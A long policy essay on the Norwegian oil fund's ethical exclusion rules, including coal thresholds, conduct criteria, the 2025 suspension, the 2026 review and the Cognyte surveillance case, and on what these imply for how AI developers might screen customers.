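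Aftenposten's report contains no argument for choosing 30 over 20 or 40. It quotes Torstein Tvedt Solberg, the Labour member who steered the matter through the committee, on how much parliament's unity strengthened the decision. The most plausible reading is that 30 was a number every party could accept, close to Venstre's 25 and high enough to avoid excluding mixed electricity companies. The Mestad Committee later proposed no change because the ministry had amended the criterion as recently as 2019, when it added absolute thresholds. The committee that reported in October 2026 would also keep the coal criterion, according to Tveitdal (2026), in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*.

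Agreement is a reasonable basis for choosing one figure from a range of similar ones, and a unanimous parliament can provide it. A developer that copied Norway's 30 per cent would lack that agreement, because its board represents shareholders, and its customers and the people under surveillance had no vote. It would need to justify the figure, or at least show what would change at 20 and 40 per cent.

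The wording changed slightly on the way into the guidelines. Aftenposten reported "more than 30 percent", while the ministry wrote "30 per cent or more", so a company at exactly 30 per cent would have been excluded only under the ministry's version. The ministry also limited the criterion to mining companies and power producers, so a railway that earns half its income from hauling coal stays in the fund, as does a company that sells digging machines only to coal mines. Norway's best-known threshold therefore never covered the coal industry's suppliers, and an AI developer would likewise be a supplier to its customers.

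### Income or operations

The drafters used two denominators because income alone would miss many coal-burning power companies. For example, a hypothetical electricity company might earn $4bn from generating power and $6bn from running the grid, with coal supplying 35 per cent of its generation. Coal would then account for $1.4bn, or 14 per cent of its income, and the company would easily pass the income test. It would fail the operations test, because 35 per cent of its operations, measured by generation, depend on coal. Failing either test was enough for exclusion.

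An AI developer has the same problem with companies whose worrying activity earns little. A telecoms company may earn almost nothing from the interception system it runs for a security ministry, even if the system handles most of its customers' calls. A rule of "30 per cent of revenue or 30 per cent of operations" would catch some of these companies, but the developer would have to define operations separately for each industry.

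Reaching 30 per cent did not lead automatically to exclusion either. The Bank "may" exclude such a company, but it first had to give weight to the company's plans to mine or burn less coal, or to earn more from renewable energy. Much like the presumptions discussed earlier, a high share created a case for exclusion that good plans could answer. Plans made sense as evidence for a shareholder who expected to hold the shares for decades. A developer that bills by the month can check the share again next year, but a compute provider about to sign a ten-year contract has more reason to ask about the customer's plans and write the answer into the contract.

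### No number: rights, war and corruption

The fund's ethical guidelines date from 2004 and are based on the Graver Committee's 2003 report. Norwegians own the fund together but do not share one moral outlook, so the guidelines had to build on norms that most of the population would support. This is called overlapping consensus, the philosopher John Rawls's term for principles that people of different religions and philosophies can each accept for their own reasons. A pacifist, a bishop and an army officer might agree that nobody should make cluster munitions while disagreeing about almost everything else to do with war.

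The test explains much of what got onto the list. The expert group on coal applied it when it asked whether energy production broke "generally accepted" norms. The Mestad Committee thought international conventions on human rights, labour and the environment were the best basis for the consensus, but conceded that some criteria have no convention behind them. The consensus can also change. According to NHH, the committee that reported in October 2026 cited the changed security situation in proposing to let the fund invest in nuclear-weapon producers from allied states.

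According to the Mestad Committee, the consensus was that the fund should earn a good return for future generations and avoid investing in companies that contribute to grossly unethical conditions. These obligations conflict in the conduct-based criteria, and the drafters dealt with this by setting a high bar for exclusion instead of a numerical threshold.

A number would have been hard to write in any case. According to *Verdier og ansvar*, the full Norwegian report by Mestad, Andresen and colleagues (2020), the Council's practice is that a few violations can be enough for exclusion if they are grave, and less grave ones can be enough if they are systematic or happen in the company's own operations. A company that commits a violation itself can also face exclusion for something less serious than a company that contributes to someone else's. A single count, such as "ten violations" or "5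 per cent of factories", would set a limit on one of these factors and leave out the others.

The Council gives two further reasons why the guidelines allowed exclusion for conduct but did not require it. Norway preferred to try influencing companies before excluding them, and nobody could realistically find and assess every company in the portfolio that might fall under the criteria.

### How high the bar was

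Walmart returned to the fund in 2019 even though, as Mestad and colleagues note, its practices still seemed to breach the International Labour Organization's conventions on freedom of association. Exclusion required a gross breach, and as a rule the company needed considerable influence over it.

Norwegian governments and committees have given six reasons for setting the bar there. Most of them depend on the fund's being a shareholder:

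| Reason for a high bar | Does it hold for a supplier of AI or computing power? |
|---|---|
| Publishing the reasons for exclusion can badly hurt a company | Weakly. A refused customer usually hears privately |
| The fund loses investment opportunities | Partly. The supplier loses revenue, and may want a high bar for that reason alone |
| Excluding many companies makes the fund harder to manage | Hardly. Turning away customers does not unbalance a portfolio |
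| The guidelines must be workable | Yes, and more so, with far more customers than the fund has companies |
| An owner that stays can influence the company | Partly. The supplier may have more influence, but it keeps supplying meanwhile |
| A few exclusions send a stronger signal than many | Hardly, unless the supplier publishes its refusals |

Developers are likely to argue that they can influence a customer by continuing to serve it. When the Norwegian fund kept a company's shares and pressed it to change, the company gained nothing new in the meantime, because it already had its capital. In 2015 the fund owned about 1.3 per cent of the world's listed shares, so its voice in any one company was small. A developer that keeps serving a surveillance company while urging it to improve continues to supply it with face matching. The developer can also make a stronger threat than a small shareholder,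 because it can switch the service off. Engagement therefore makes more sense for a supplier if it suspends the harmful use before talking.

On balance, these reasons support a lower bar for a supplier than for the fund, at least where the supplier's product would directly serve the harmful activity. The workability argument counts against this, because it supports using a simple preliminary test, which a percentage can provide, instead of fully investigating everyone.

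### What counted as contributing

The Council's first recommendation under the human rights criterion, in 2005, concerned the oil company Total and set out four conditions for exclusion. There had to be a visible connection between the company's business and the violations. Those who committed the violations had to be serving the company's interests or making its operations easier. The company had to have taken part, or known about the violations and failed to try to prevent them. And the violations had to be continuing, or the risk of future ones had to be unacceptable.

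The Council later dropped the condition about the company's interests, which matters when applying the test to suppliers. Under the 2005 wording, nearly every seller of surveillance tools would have fallen outside the test, because a security ministry does not arrest dissidents to serve its software vendor's interests. The Mestad Committee's own test for closeness is broader still, covering whether a company may "cause, facilitate or encourage" its business associate's violation. The committee would require less closeness where the violation is particularly serious and foreseeable.

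Selling something useful to a wrongdoer was still not enough by itself. In 2006 the Council considered whether a power company would be complicit if it supplied electricity to illegal Israeli settlements on the West Bank. It did not know exactly how the supply worked, but thought it would take a great deal for supplying civilians with electricity to count as unethical. In its later cases on war, the Council has asked how important a company's contribution was to the violation, whether it was sporadic, and whether the company supplied products or services specially adapted to the conflict.

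These questions apply to AI more easily than anything else in the guidelines because they are already about supply. General access to a model that translates and summarises is like the electricity. A model that a developer has tuned to read intercepted messages in one region's dialect is specially adapted. The developer's records of what it built would help to tell the two apart, but the customer's revenue share doesn't.

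### Lists of states

Developers worried about abusive governments may prefer a list of countries. The Norwegian fund's mandate barred it from buying the government bonds of states under comprehensive United Nations sanctions, or under other very extensive international measures that Norway had joined. The ministry decided which states were on this list. The guidelines also barred the fund from investing in companies that sold arms to these states.

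The Mestad Committee called the list of states objective and straightforward but conceded that it had made little difference. In 2020 the list contained North Korea and Syria, where the fund would hardly have invested anyway, and no company was then excluded for selling arms to either. Iran and Myanmar had been on it earlier. The committee's draft would have kept the flat ban on companies that sold arms to listed states, but in 2021 the ministry moved it to the conduct-based criteria, so that exclusion even for a sale to a listed state depended on whether there was an "unacceptable risk".

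A longer list would need a way of deciding which states belong on it. The committee found none of the many international country rankings suitable as a basis for automatic restrictions, because they were too uncertain and varied in accuracy. Excluding whole countries would also affect companies that had done nothing wrong. But the committee thought a poor ranking should prompt more care with the companies concerned. If a company in a high-risk setting refused to answer questions, that could contribute to the risk being judged unacceptable.

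The Council agreed with much of this in its reply, but thought the fund should ideally avoid investments with extremely high ethical risk from the outset. It reasoned that in closed countries journalists and civil society often cannot document abuses, and independent field studies can be dangerous. Western companies, which the press watches, were therefore easier to exclude than companies in repressive states. Any developer that relies on news reports to judge its customers will have the same bias. A developer can partly correct for this by using a country ranking to decide whom to question, and then counting a refusal to answer against the applicant.

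The Mestad Committee proposed, and the ministry adopted, a new conduct-based criterion for arms sales to states at war. The committee intended the criterion to cover weapons that can directly harm civilians, and violations that reflect failings over time, for example in choosing targets. It did not intend to cover sales to warring states with proper systems for telling civilians from combatants. The Council expected getting reliable information to be the main difficulty, and planned to draw on UN reports, court papers, open databases and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

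### Other investors' numbers

Three public decisions in 2015 set very different thresholds for divesting from coal companies. The Church of England's investing bodies announced that they would divest from companies with more than 10 per cent of their revenue from thermal coal or oil sands. Norway's parliament chose 30 per cent. California passed a law requiring its two largest public pension funds to sell their holdings in companies that took 50 per cent or more of their revenue from mining thermal coal.

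Others have since gone much lower. KLP, a pension company owned by Norwegian municipalities, moved to 5 per cent in 2019. In 2020 the European Union set a coal limit of 1 per cent for "Paris-aligned" benchmarks, which are share indexes meant to follow a path consistent with the Paris climate agreement.

Islamic finance has its own tradition of numerical limits. The Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions (AAOIFI), a standard-setter in Bahrain, lets Muslims invest in a company with a lawful main business if its income from forbidden sources and interest-bearing debt stay below set limits.

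| Rule-maker | Activity | Number | Denominator | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church of England investing bodies | Thermal coal and oil sands; separately, strategic military supplies | More than 10 per cent for each | Company revenue | For the fuels, care for the environment and justice for the poor |
| California's 2015 coal law | Mining thermal coal | 50 per cent or more | Company revenue | Burning coal drives climate change |
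| KLP, from 2019 | Coal | 5 per cent | Company revenue | Limiting climate change |
| EU Paris-aligned benchmarks, as adopted in 2020 | Coal; oil; gas; controversial weapons | 1; 10; 50 per cent; any involvement | Company revenue for the fuels | Consistency with the Paris Agreement |
| AAOIFI | Forbidden income; interest-bearing debt | 5 per cent; 30 per cent | Total income; market value of the company | Avoiding hardship, since few listed companies are free of interest |

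The coal thresholds range from 1 to 50 per cent because the rules had different purposes. California used 50 per cent to identify companies that mainly mine coal, while the EU used 1 per cent to remove nearly all coal from an index, allowing for a trace. Before choosing a number, a developer likewise has to decide whether it objects to surveillance companies or to supplying any company with a surveillance business.

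Most of the reasons in the last column justify avoiding the activity but not the specific number. Islamic finance is a partial exception. Some screens limit debt to one third instead of AAOIFI's 30 per cent, and scholars who defend the third often cite a saying of the Prophet Muhammad that a third is already much. He was speaking about how much of an estate a person may leave by will, so the argument applies a figure from inheritance law to company debt, a step critics can dispute.

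The denominators also differ. Some Islamic index providers divide a company's debt by its total assets, while AAOIFI divides it by market value. A hypothetical company with $350m of debt, $1bn of assets and a market value of $2bn has a ratio of 35 per cent by assets and 17.5 per cent by market value. If its share price halves, the second ratio doubles to 35 per cent and the company fails both tests without any new borrowing.

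AAOIFI also has a rule for companies under the limit. A shareholder in a company with 3 per cent forbidden income, for example, must give away the corresponding part of the earnings. Most investors' rules require nothing when the share is below the threshold. A similar rule would achieve little for an AI developer, because the developer could donate everything it earned from a customer's small surveillance unit and the unit would still be using the model.

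The Church of England's approach to weapons looks the most useful for AI. It excludes companies involved in indiscriminate weapons, such as nuclear arms and cluster munitions, at any level, and applies the 10 per cent limit to other military supplies. This fits the common view that some weapons are always wrong while ordinary defence work is acceptable in moderation. A developer could do the same, though it would do better to apply the percentage to the customer's use of the model than to the customer's revenue, for the reasons given earlier.

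None of these rule-makers set a percentage for surveillance. An electricity company knows how many tonnes of coal each plant burns, but the same camera software can count shoppers or track dissidents, and the seller's accounts record both uses as sales of one product. The Mestad Committee asked for care over human rights violations linked to surveillance technology, but it kept the subject under the human rights criterion and proposed no product ban. Whether a seller of face-tracking software stayed in the Norwegian fund therefore depended on how its buyers used the software and how much the seller had helped them.

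## Administrative records: how thresholds are audited and revised

A 30 per cent coal threshold cannot be applied until someone has calculated the coal share of each mining company and power producer in the portfolio. In Norway this work starts with a consultant, whom the Council on Ethics pays to monitor the Norwegian fund's holdings for banned products such as cluster munitions and tobacco. According to *Work under the various criteria*, a chapter of the Council's report on 2025, the consultant also reports any coal companies it comes across to the Council, which passes the information to Norges Bank. The Bank makes its own assessment.

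Norges Bank Investment Management, the arm of the central bank that runs the fund, then makes a recommendation to the Bank's Executive Board, which decides. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Decisions to exclude companies from the Government Pension Fund Global* reproduces an announcement of several exclusions. The board excluded the power company Evergy and the investment group Washington H. Soul Pattinson over coal, on the fund manager's recommendation, and the textile company Texwinca over human rights violations, on the Council's recommendation. The board had not independently assessed every aspect of the case against Texwinca but was satisfied that the company met the criterion.

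In coal cases, the organisation that holds the shares also calculates the percentage, recommends a measure and decides on it. An AI developer's employees would be in the same position when they assessed a paying customer. The arrangement is tolerable for coal because the fund buys shares in listed companies, which have to publish accounts, so anyone can redo the calculation. Many of a developer's customers would be private firms that publish no accounts, so the developer would have to show their figures to an outside auditor or ask the public to trust its calculation.

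### Which company, and which figure

The guidelines counted a company's own coal business and that of entities it controls. Group accounts normally include all of a subsidiary's revenue but none of the revenue of a company in which the parent has only a minority stake. Suppose a company with $700m of its own revenue, none of it from coal, owns 51 per cent of a coal miner with revenue of $350m. Its coal share is $350m out of $1,050m, or 33 per cent, which is over the threshold. If it sells a 2 per cent stake in the miner and loses control, its coal share drops to zero. Counting the miner's revenue in proportion to the stake would give about 20 per cent before and after the sale.

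A developer that checks only for companies a customer controls would miss a 49 per cent stake in a spyware firm. Counting each stake in proportion to its size removes the abrupt change at the point of control, but it requires the customer to disclose its minority stakes.

When Norges Bank excluded a coal company, it also excluded the company's unlisted subsidiaries if they issued bonds, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Third tranche of coal exclusions from the Government Pension Fund Global* (2017). It made an exception for green bonds and for subsidiaries with significant renewable energy activity, so the fund could go on lending to the wind-power arm of a group whose shares it had sold. Few investor rules are closer to an AI developer serving a company's hospitals while refusing its arms division. This one worked because a bond, like a supply contract, is made with a single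 legal entity.

A large group can still own a coal business and stay below the percentage threshold if its other businesses are big enough. The Norwegian government's *Observation and exclusion of companies* lists 11 coal companies under observation at the end of 2025, including Berkshire Hathaway Energy and its subsidiary MidAmerican Energy. Their ultimate parent, Berkshire Hathaway, is not on the list. The coal criterion would be unlikely to apply to it, because most of its revenue comes from insurance, railways and many other businesses.

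A company may also not report coal separately, and the guidelines contain no instruction on which figure to use instead. Suppose a power company has 12,000 megawatts (MW) of capacity, 4,000 of it coal-fired. Coal is 33 per cent of its capacity, but if the coal plants run 40 per cent of the time and the other plants 70 per cent, coal accounts for only 22 per cent of its electricity. An analyst with only a list of power stations would put the company over the threshold, while one with production data would put it under.

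Norges Bank could put a company under observation when its case was doubtful, and in conduct cases the Council on Ethics could count a failure to answer against the company.

A developer would encounter missing figures far more often, and estimates of a surveillance share would vary at least as much, since counting engineers, products or government contracts could each give a different answer. The rule would need to fix in advance which estimate counts and what happens to an applicant who provides nothing. A developer is better placed than the Norwegian fund to get the figures, because it can require them before opening an account. The fund can buy a company's shares without the company's cooperation, so it often had to investigate companies that had no obligation to answer.

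### Observation and the way back

Observation mostly gave companies over the coal threshold time to carry out plans to cut their coal. The Norwegian government's *List of excluded companies by 31. desember 2023* has 12 coal companies under observation, and ten of them were still under observation two years later.

Norges Bank put Southern Company, a US electricity group, under observation in 2016 because of its coal power. By the time the Bank removed it from observation, some time after 2023, Southern had cut its coal capacity and production to well below the threshold, according to the pensions magazine IPE. Observation did Southern little harm, as the fund remained a large shareholder throughout, with NOK8.54bn in its shares.

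A developer that "observed" a surveillance company in the same way would keep selling to it for seven years or more. The developer would have to combine observation with an end date and a limit on what the customer can use.

The Council set an end date for each observation it handled, normally four years out, and wrote status reports in the meantime. Between 2015 and 2025 Norges Bank put 23 companies under observation after a recommendation from the Council. In seven of these cases the Council had recommended exclusion, but the Bank chose the milder measure. In ten more cases the Bank chose to talk to the company as a shareholder, an option the Council had no power to recommend. Over the same years 12 observations ended, two in exclusion and ten because the risk was no longer unacceptable.

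Exclusion had no fixed term. The Council on Ethics reviewed every excluded company each year and recommended readmission if the grounds for exclusion no longer applied, and the Bank readmitted 20 companies this way from 2015 to 2025. The Bank itself reviewed companies excluded under the coal rule, and told IPE that it did so continuously. A coal company could work out when it would qualify for readmission, but a company that had mistreated migrant workers had to persuade the Council that it had changed. The Council had found in factory inspections that good written policies often made little difference to working conditions, so it asked for risk assessments, action plans and evidence that whistleblowing channels worked.

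Refused AI customers need both kinds of route for getting a refusal reversed. A customer whose share of revenue from surveillance has fallen from 35 to 20 per cent can show this with accounts, but a customer that a developer cut off for misuse can offer little beyond promises. A responsible-use policy on its website should count for little, as a factory's code of conduct does.

### Where the information ran out

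PFAS are industrial chemicals that do not break down in nature and can build up in people and animals. Many of the world's largest producers were in the fund's portfolio, and in 2025 the Council examined companies that made or used the chemicals on a large scale. It could not get specific information on which substances each company produced, or how much, and it found very little on producers in Asia. It therefore could not tell whether one company's output was worse than another's, and it ended the inquiry the same year.

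A percentage threshold would not have helped the inquiry, which lacked the figures needed to calculate the percentage. The coal rule works because power stations and mines are large, visible and few, and because companies publish figures in tonnes and megawatts. Surveillance software is more like PFAS, because its sales figures do not separate harmless uses from harmful ones.

The Council had trouble even with simpler products. The Norwegian fund holds shares in far more companies than most investors with ethical rules, and the Council was not sure that the screening firms it hired covered them all. When it invited new bids for the monitoring work in 2025, it found that suppliers struggled to follow the news equally well in every region, especially in emerging markets. More than half the companies in the portfolio were Asian, but they made up only 18 per cent of its value. North American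 companies made up 20 per cent of the number and 57 per cent of the value. The screening firms focus on large Western companies because most of their clients care about those.

The gap would be worse for a developer buying the same screening service, because its smallest customers would include many firms that no screening company has looked at. Also, a small firm with one bad client can do as much harm with a model as a large one.

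In the Gulf states, the Council could not commission on-site investigations for security reasons and relied on news media and credible campaign groups. In oil-producing areas it struggled to prove that a company's pollution had caused local people's illnesses. Developers would have similar difficulty connecting a model's output with a particular arrest. Unlike the Council, they hold the customer's own requests to the model, at least where they sell directly.

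Because information was scarce, the Council chose its targets by registering corruption allegations, sorting them by industry and ranking the companies by risk. In 2025 it reviewed 44 casino and gambling companies together for money laundering and picked three for closer investigation. Reviewing similar companies together also let it calibrate its findings, since an investigator who has seen ten factories in one country knows what is ordinary there. A developer could review all its customers in one field together, for example facial recognition, and would learn more than from reviewing them separately.

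### Sixty-five companies against four

In 2016, Norway introduced two climate-related criteria, the coal rule and a criterion covering acts or omissions that lead to "unacceptable" greenhouse gas emissions. Under the second, emissions are measured for the company as a whole, with no figure for what is unacceptable.

| | Coal criterion | Climate criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the rule | 30 per cent; since 2019 also 20 million tonnes or 10,000 MW | None |
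| Who assessed companies | Norges Bank | The Council; in practice Norges Bank since 2022 |
| Companies excluded at the end of 2025 | 65 | 4 |

The Council's count of 65 coal exclusions at the end of 2025 is better than Tveitdal's figure of over 70. The number can't have risen since, because the Bank has been unable to exclude any companies. All four companies under the climate criterion are Canadian, including Suncor Energy, Cenovus Energy and Canadian Natural Resources.

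The coal rule, which used a percentage, was quicker to apply than the climate criterion, which set a general standard. Norges Bank had excluded 69 companies under the coal rule by March 2017, about a year after it took effect, but officials spent three years establishing what the climate criterion required. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Strengthens and clarifies the ethical guidelines* (2019), the Bank had asked what parts of the climate criterion meant. The ministry answered that assessors should weigh emissions, emissions relative to output, plans and climate frameworks together. Siv Jensen, the finance minister, said this would make it possible to use the criterion.

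The totals are much weaker evidence that numbers make a rule stricter. Coal companies are a known group, and a 30 per cent threshold was low enough to catch many of them. An 80 per cent threshold might have caught a dozen. The climate criterion was meant for extreme cases in any industry, and the coal rule had already removed many of the heaviest emitters before anyone applied the climate criterion. Different institutions also ran the two rules at first, and the Council had to meet a higher standard.

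Rules without a numerical threshold can also exclude many companies. The Council's recommendations account for 115 of the fund's exclusions, although that count includes flat product bans. Norwegian asset manager Storebrand's *Exclusion List Q4 2025* has 143 companies under coal and 144 entries based on conduct. Of the 144, 90 are under human rights and international law, 42 under the environment and 12 under corruption and financial crime, and some companies may appear twice.

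Exclusion counts also leave out what each exclusion cost and how many were mistakes. The Council had a budget of NOK20.3m in 2025 and worked on 363 companies, or about NOK56,000 for each. At that rate, a developer with 50,000 applicants would spend NOK2.8bn on assessing them. The Council closed 174 of the 261 cases it opened in 2025 without sending Norges Bank a recommendation or other information. Comparing this with the coal rule would require knowing how many coal companies the Bank examined but did not exclude.

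These totals also don't measure harm avoided. A developer that reported only 65 refusals under a numerical rule and four under a general one would tell the public very little. It would also need to report how many customers it had assessed, how much of the worrying activity remained among those it accepted, and how many of the refused companies it later judged harmless.

### Tonnes and megawatts

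In April 2019 the finance ministry proposed adding two absolute thresholds to the coal criterion, one for companies that mine more than 20 million tonnes of thermal coal a year and one for those with more than 10,000 MW of coal power capacity. The 30 per cent tests stayed. The ministry wanted to reach companies whose coal business was large in absolute terms but a small share of the group. A power company with 12,000 MW of coal in a fleet of 60,000 MW passes the percentage test at 20 per cent, though it has more coal capacity than most companies that fail it. Similarly, at an assumed $80 a tonne, 20 million tonnes of coal bring in $1.6bn, about 3 per cent of revenue for a mining group with sales of $50bn.

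The ministry did not explain in its announcement why the threshold is 20 million tonnes rather than 15 or 25. Venstre had proposed the same figure in 2015, when parliament adopted only a percentage threshold. The fund's owners added a size threshold after about three years of using percentages alone.

The new thresholds took effect on 1 September 2019. The trade publication Power Technology, using a list of coal companies from the campaign group Urgewald, expected the fund to sell AGL Energy of Australia, Enel of Italy and Uniper of Germany. The Bank instead put Enel and Uniper under observation, together with the US power company Vistra and the mining group BHP, whose main products include iron ore and copper, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Campaigners could predict from public data which companies would exceed the thresholds, but not what the Bank would do, because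 it also weighed companies' plans.

By the end of 2025, Enel and BHP were no longer under observation, while Uniper and Vistra still were. The coal exclusion list had 65 companies, down from 69 in March 2017, even though the criterion had become broader. Readmissions probably explain much of this, though the way the Bank counts subsidiaries may also matter.

Selling the shares also took time. Several of the companies the Bank excluded under the new thresholds had thinly traded shares, so it delayed the announcement until it had sold its holdings. A developer can close an account in an afternoon, but a compute provider may need more time, as the fund did, because it may want to find another tenant for the data centre before telling the old one to leave.

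The 2019 change supports the earlier comparison of companies A and B, since an investor that began with only a percentage threshold had to add a measure of size. An AI developer could start with a measure of size, such as a limit of $1m of use a year for surveillance work, whatever the customer's total revenue, provided it can tell which use is for surveillance.

### A bulldozer maker and a suspension

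The next revision began with a case under the conduct-based criteria. In August 2025, during an election campaign, the newspaper Aftenposten revealed that the fund had invested in a company that maintained bombers the Israeli air force used in Gaza. Kirsti Bergstø, leader of the Socialist Left Party, then said her party would not negotiate a budget with the governing Labour Party until the fund had sold its stakes in several companies, and the leader of the Red Party demanded an extraordinary session of parliament (Wergeland and Lydersen, *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk*, NRK, 2026).

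On 25 August the fund announced that it was pulling out of five Israeli banks and the US machinery maker Caterpillar, whose bulldozers, in the Council's assessment, were used to unlawfully destroy Palestinian property. The US State Department immediately and sharply criticized the Caterpillar decision.

On 23 October Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, called for a review of the ethical framework. Parliament agreed in early November, by 85 votes to 17 according to European Pensions' *Norway's parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*, and told the government to keep the fund broadly diversified and suspend the Council's recommendations. The interim guidelines followed on 7 November, less than eleven weeks after the Caterpillar announcement. Cecilie Hellestveit, a specialist in the law of war, left the Council three days later.

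The American reaction probably contributed to the suspension of exclusions, but the order of events does not prove it. The government gave other reasons. In the Norwegian government's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework*, Stoltenberg said that it had become harder to determine what counts as contributing to serious violations. According to the review committee's mandate, a fund unable to own the world's largest companies would struggle to remain a global index fund, one that holds a slice of the whole market. That concern is itself connected to the United States, since North American companies make up 57 per cent of the fund's share portfolio by value. Domestic anger over Gaza does not explain why all exclusions were suspended, because the left-wing parties that started the dispute wanted more of them.

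The coal thresholds were in the same document as the conduct-based criteria, so parliament suspended them together, although nobody in this dispute had complained about coal. Norges Bank had over the years excluded US power companies such as NRG Energy, Xcel Energy and DTE Energy under the coal rule. Numerical exclusions may cause less offence than judgements about conduct, since a company at 45 per cent coal can't easily call the figure an insult. But the difference could also be because Caterpillar is far better known than these companies, and its case concerned a war in which the US government had taken a side. The episode does show that if a developer keeps its percentage rules and its case-by-case refusals in one policy, a dispute over one refusal can get the whole policy suspended.

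Under the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's interim guidelines, companies can still be removed from the coal exclusion list but not added to it, and plans to burn less coal still count in their favour. A company that crosses a threshold becomes a candidate for dialogue with the Bank instead. The Council had issued 17 recommendations to exclude companies in 2025, and the Bank was to use any it had not decided on by 7 November as information for its work as a shareholder.

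Outsiders can also no longer tell whether the fund has acted on a company over the threshold. The Council does not publish the risk assessments it now sends to the Bank, though it applies the same standard as it did for recommendations. The Bank may still sell shares within its ordinary investment mandate, but it does not name the companies whose shares it sells because of financial risk. It made 11 such sales over climate and nature risks in 2025 and ten in 2024, according to Trellis, a news site on corporate sustainability.

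### The committee's proposals

A nine-member committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank, delivered its report, *Responsible Financial Management* (NOU 2026: 11), on 15 October 2026. The committee proposed changes to who decides and to one of the flat bans, but none to the coal and climate criteria, including the 30 per cent threshold that parliament had picked eleven years earlier.

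That ban covers nuclear weapons, but the committee would exempt companies based in nuclear-weapon states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and are allied with Norway: the United States, Britain and France. Stoltenberg called it a paradox that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear deterrent while its fund cannot invest in the companies that make the deterrent credible. Hans Andreas Limi of the Progress Party added that Norway buys defence equipment from companies it refuses to own (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026).

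The opponents mostly reject the premise that an ally's nuclear weapons are different. Raymond Johansen, a Labour politician and former mayor of Oslo, said that anyone who saw nuclear weapons as an investment opportunity had not understood the risk they pose. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026) reported that the Norwegian Red Cross called the proposal a life-threatening signal. They object to the product itself, which was the original reason for a ban without a minimum share.

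An AI developer could adopt a similar exception, for instance by refusing all work on autonomous weapons except for allied states. This would be easy to apply because treaties and alliances have lists of members. The Norwegian exception depends on where the producer is based, but Stoltenberg's argument is about whose defence the weapons serve. A developer would do better to base its exception on the end user, since a contractor in an allied country may have customers elsewhere.

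The committee's other large change would let Norges Bank choose the measure once the Council has found an unacceptable risk. The Bank would generally try to influence the company as an owner first, and exclude it if that failed. Tveitdal reports that financial considerations could sometimes outweigh ethical ones, because the committee thinks extensive exclusions could limit the fund's opportunities and weaken long-term returns. The Nordic Center for Sustainable Finance replied that this would in practice weaken the fund's climate requirements, even with the coal and climate criteria unchanged.

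The centre's objection is a good one. A 30 per cent threshold means something different when crossing it leads to a sale than when it leads to dialogue, and perhaps then to a judgement that selling would cost too much. The same would be true at a developer where safety staff calculated the percentages and commercial managers chose the response. Separating the finding from the decision can still help if the finding is public, because outsiders can then see when managers have overridden it. Accounts of the report differ on how much would be public. According to NHH, the committee wants the public to go on learning which companies the fund excludes and why. Skurdal (2026), in *Slaget står i Ap*, an editorial in the left-wing newspaper Klassekampen, says the proposals allow more secrecy. Both could be right if findings that end in dialogue stay private.

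Hellestveit and Johan H. Andresen, a former chair of the Council, are among the most prominent critics of the new division of labour. They called it irresponsible to sideline the Council in 2025 and warned against changing a tested model. Bjørnar Moxnes of the Red Party pointed out that during the review, the value of the fund's Israeli shares grew twice as fast as the rest of the fund while the Council could not recommend sales. NRK notes that rising share prices caused the growth and that the fund had cut the number of Israeli companies it owned. Three large newspapers, VG, Dagens Næringsliv and Aftenposten, supported the committee.

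The government did not take a position on the day. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said it would send the report out for consultation, then form an opinion and make a proposal to parliament. The Socialist Left and the Greens, whose votes Labour needs for its budget, oppose investment in nuclear-weapon makers, as do Labour's youth wing and many others in the party. The Progress Party was positive and the Conservatives called the report a good starting point, so a majority for the nuclear exception would probably have to come from Labour and the right.

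## Case decisions: surveillance sellers, arms sales and abusive states

Caterpillar, the US machinery maker, had revenue of $64.8bn in 2024. Early in 2025 the US government approved a sale of Caterpillar bulldozers to Israel for an estimated $295m, less than half of one per cent of that revenue. No plausible revenue threshold would have excluded the company, but the Council on Ethics recommended excluding it in July 2025 under one of the conduct-based criteria, which set no numerical threshold.

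### Cognyte and what a seller must have known

Cognyte, an Israeli company that sells surveillance software, has more than 1,000 customers in over 100 countries and gets most of its revenue from national governments. Surveillance companies and their clients keep their dealings secret, so the Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude Cognyte Software Ltd from investment* (2022) relies on investigations by others.

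A telecoms company in South Sudan paid Cognyte's former parent, Verint, at least $762,236 between 2015 and 2017 at the authorities' behest, according to documents seen by Amnesty International. The country's security services were accused of torture and murder. A participant in Verint training in Azerbaijan told the newspaper Haaretz that people there wanted to know how to discover "sexual inclinations" through Facebook. In December 2021 Meta, which owns Facebook, reported deleting about 100 accounts that Cognyte had created to trick people, including journalists and politicians, into giving up information.

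Most of these accusations concerned Verint, which spun off Cognyte in 2021. The Council counted them against Cognyte because the new company had taken over the surveillance business, including its customers, staff and offices, and earned around 90 per cent of its revenue from existing customers. That was the only percentage in the Council's reasoning, and it measured continuity with the old business. A percentage threshold for surveillance business would have led to different results before and after the split, because the same business was first a division of Verint and then a whole listed company.

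The Council assessed how serious the abuses were and found accusations of abduction and torture in several countries, with sexual minorities among the victims. It only had to judge the company's contribution, so it did not decide whether any state had broken the law. Cognyte was closely linked to the abuses because it customised its software for each client, trained the client's staff and maintained the system. The abuses were also foreseeable, because watching political opponents is an obvious use for such tools and the company "must have known" about the public accusations against its customers. Cognyte answered that its products prevent crime and terrorism. The Council accepted that they might, but found that this did not rule out their use in serious abuses.

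Cognyte's account of its own precautions seems to have settled the case. The Council corresponded with the company for almost a year. Cognyte cited internal guidelines, which contained nothing about the risk in question, and declined to comment on specific allegations. It also wrote that Meta had not taken "any actions against Cognyte". The Council could not establish that the company was taking appropriate measures, and counted that uncertainty against it. Much of the evidence was second-hand, and nobody had traced a particular arrest to a particular Cognyte product, but only Cognyte could have cleared up the doubt.

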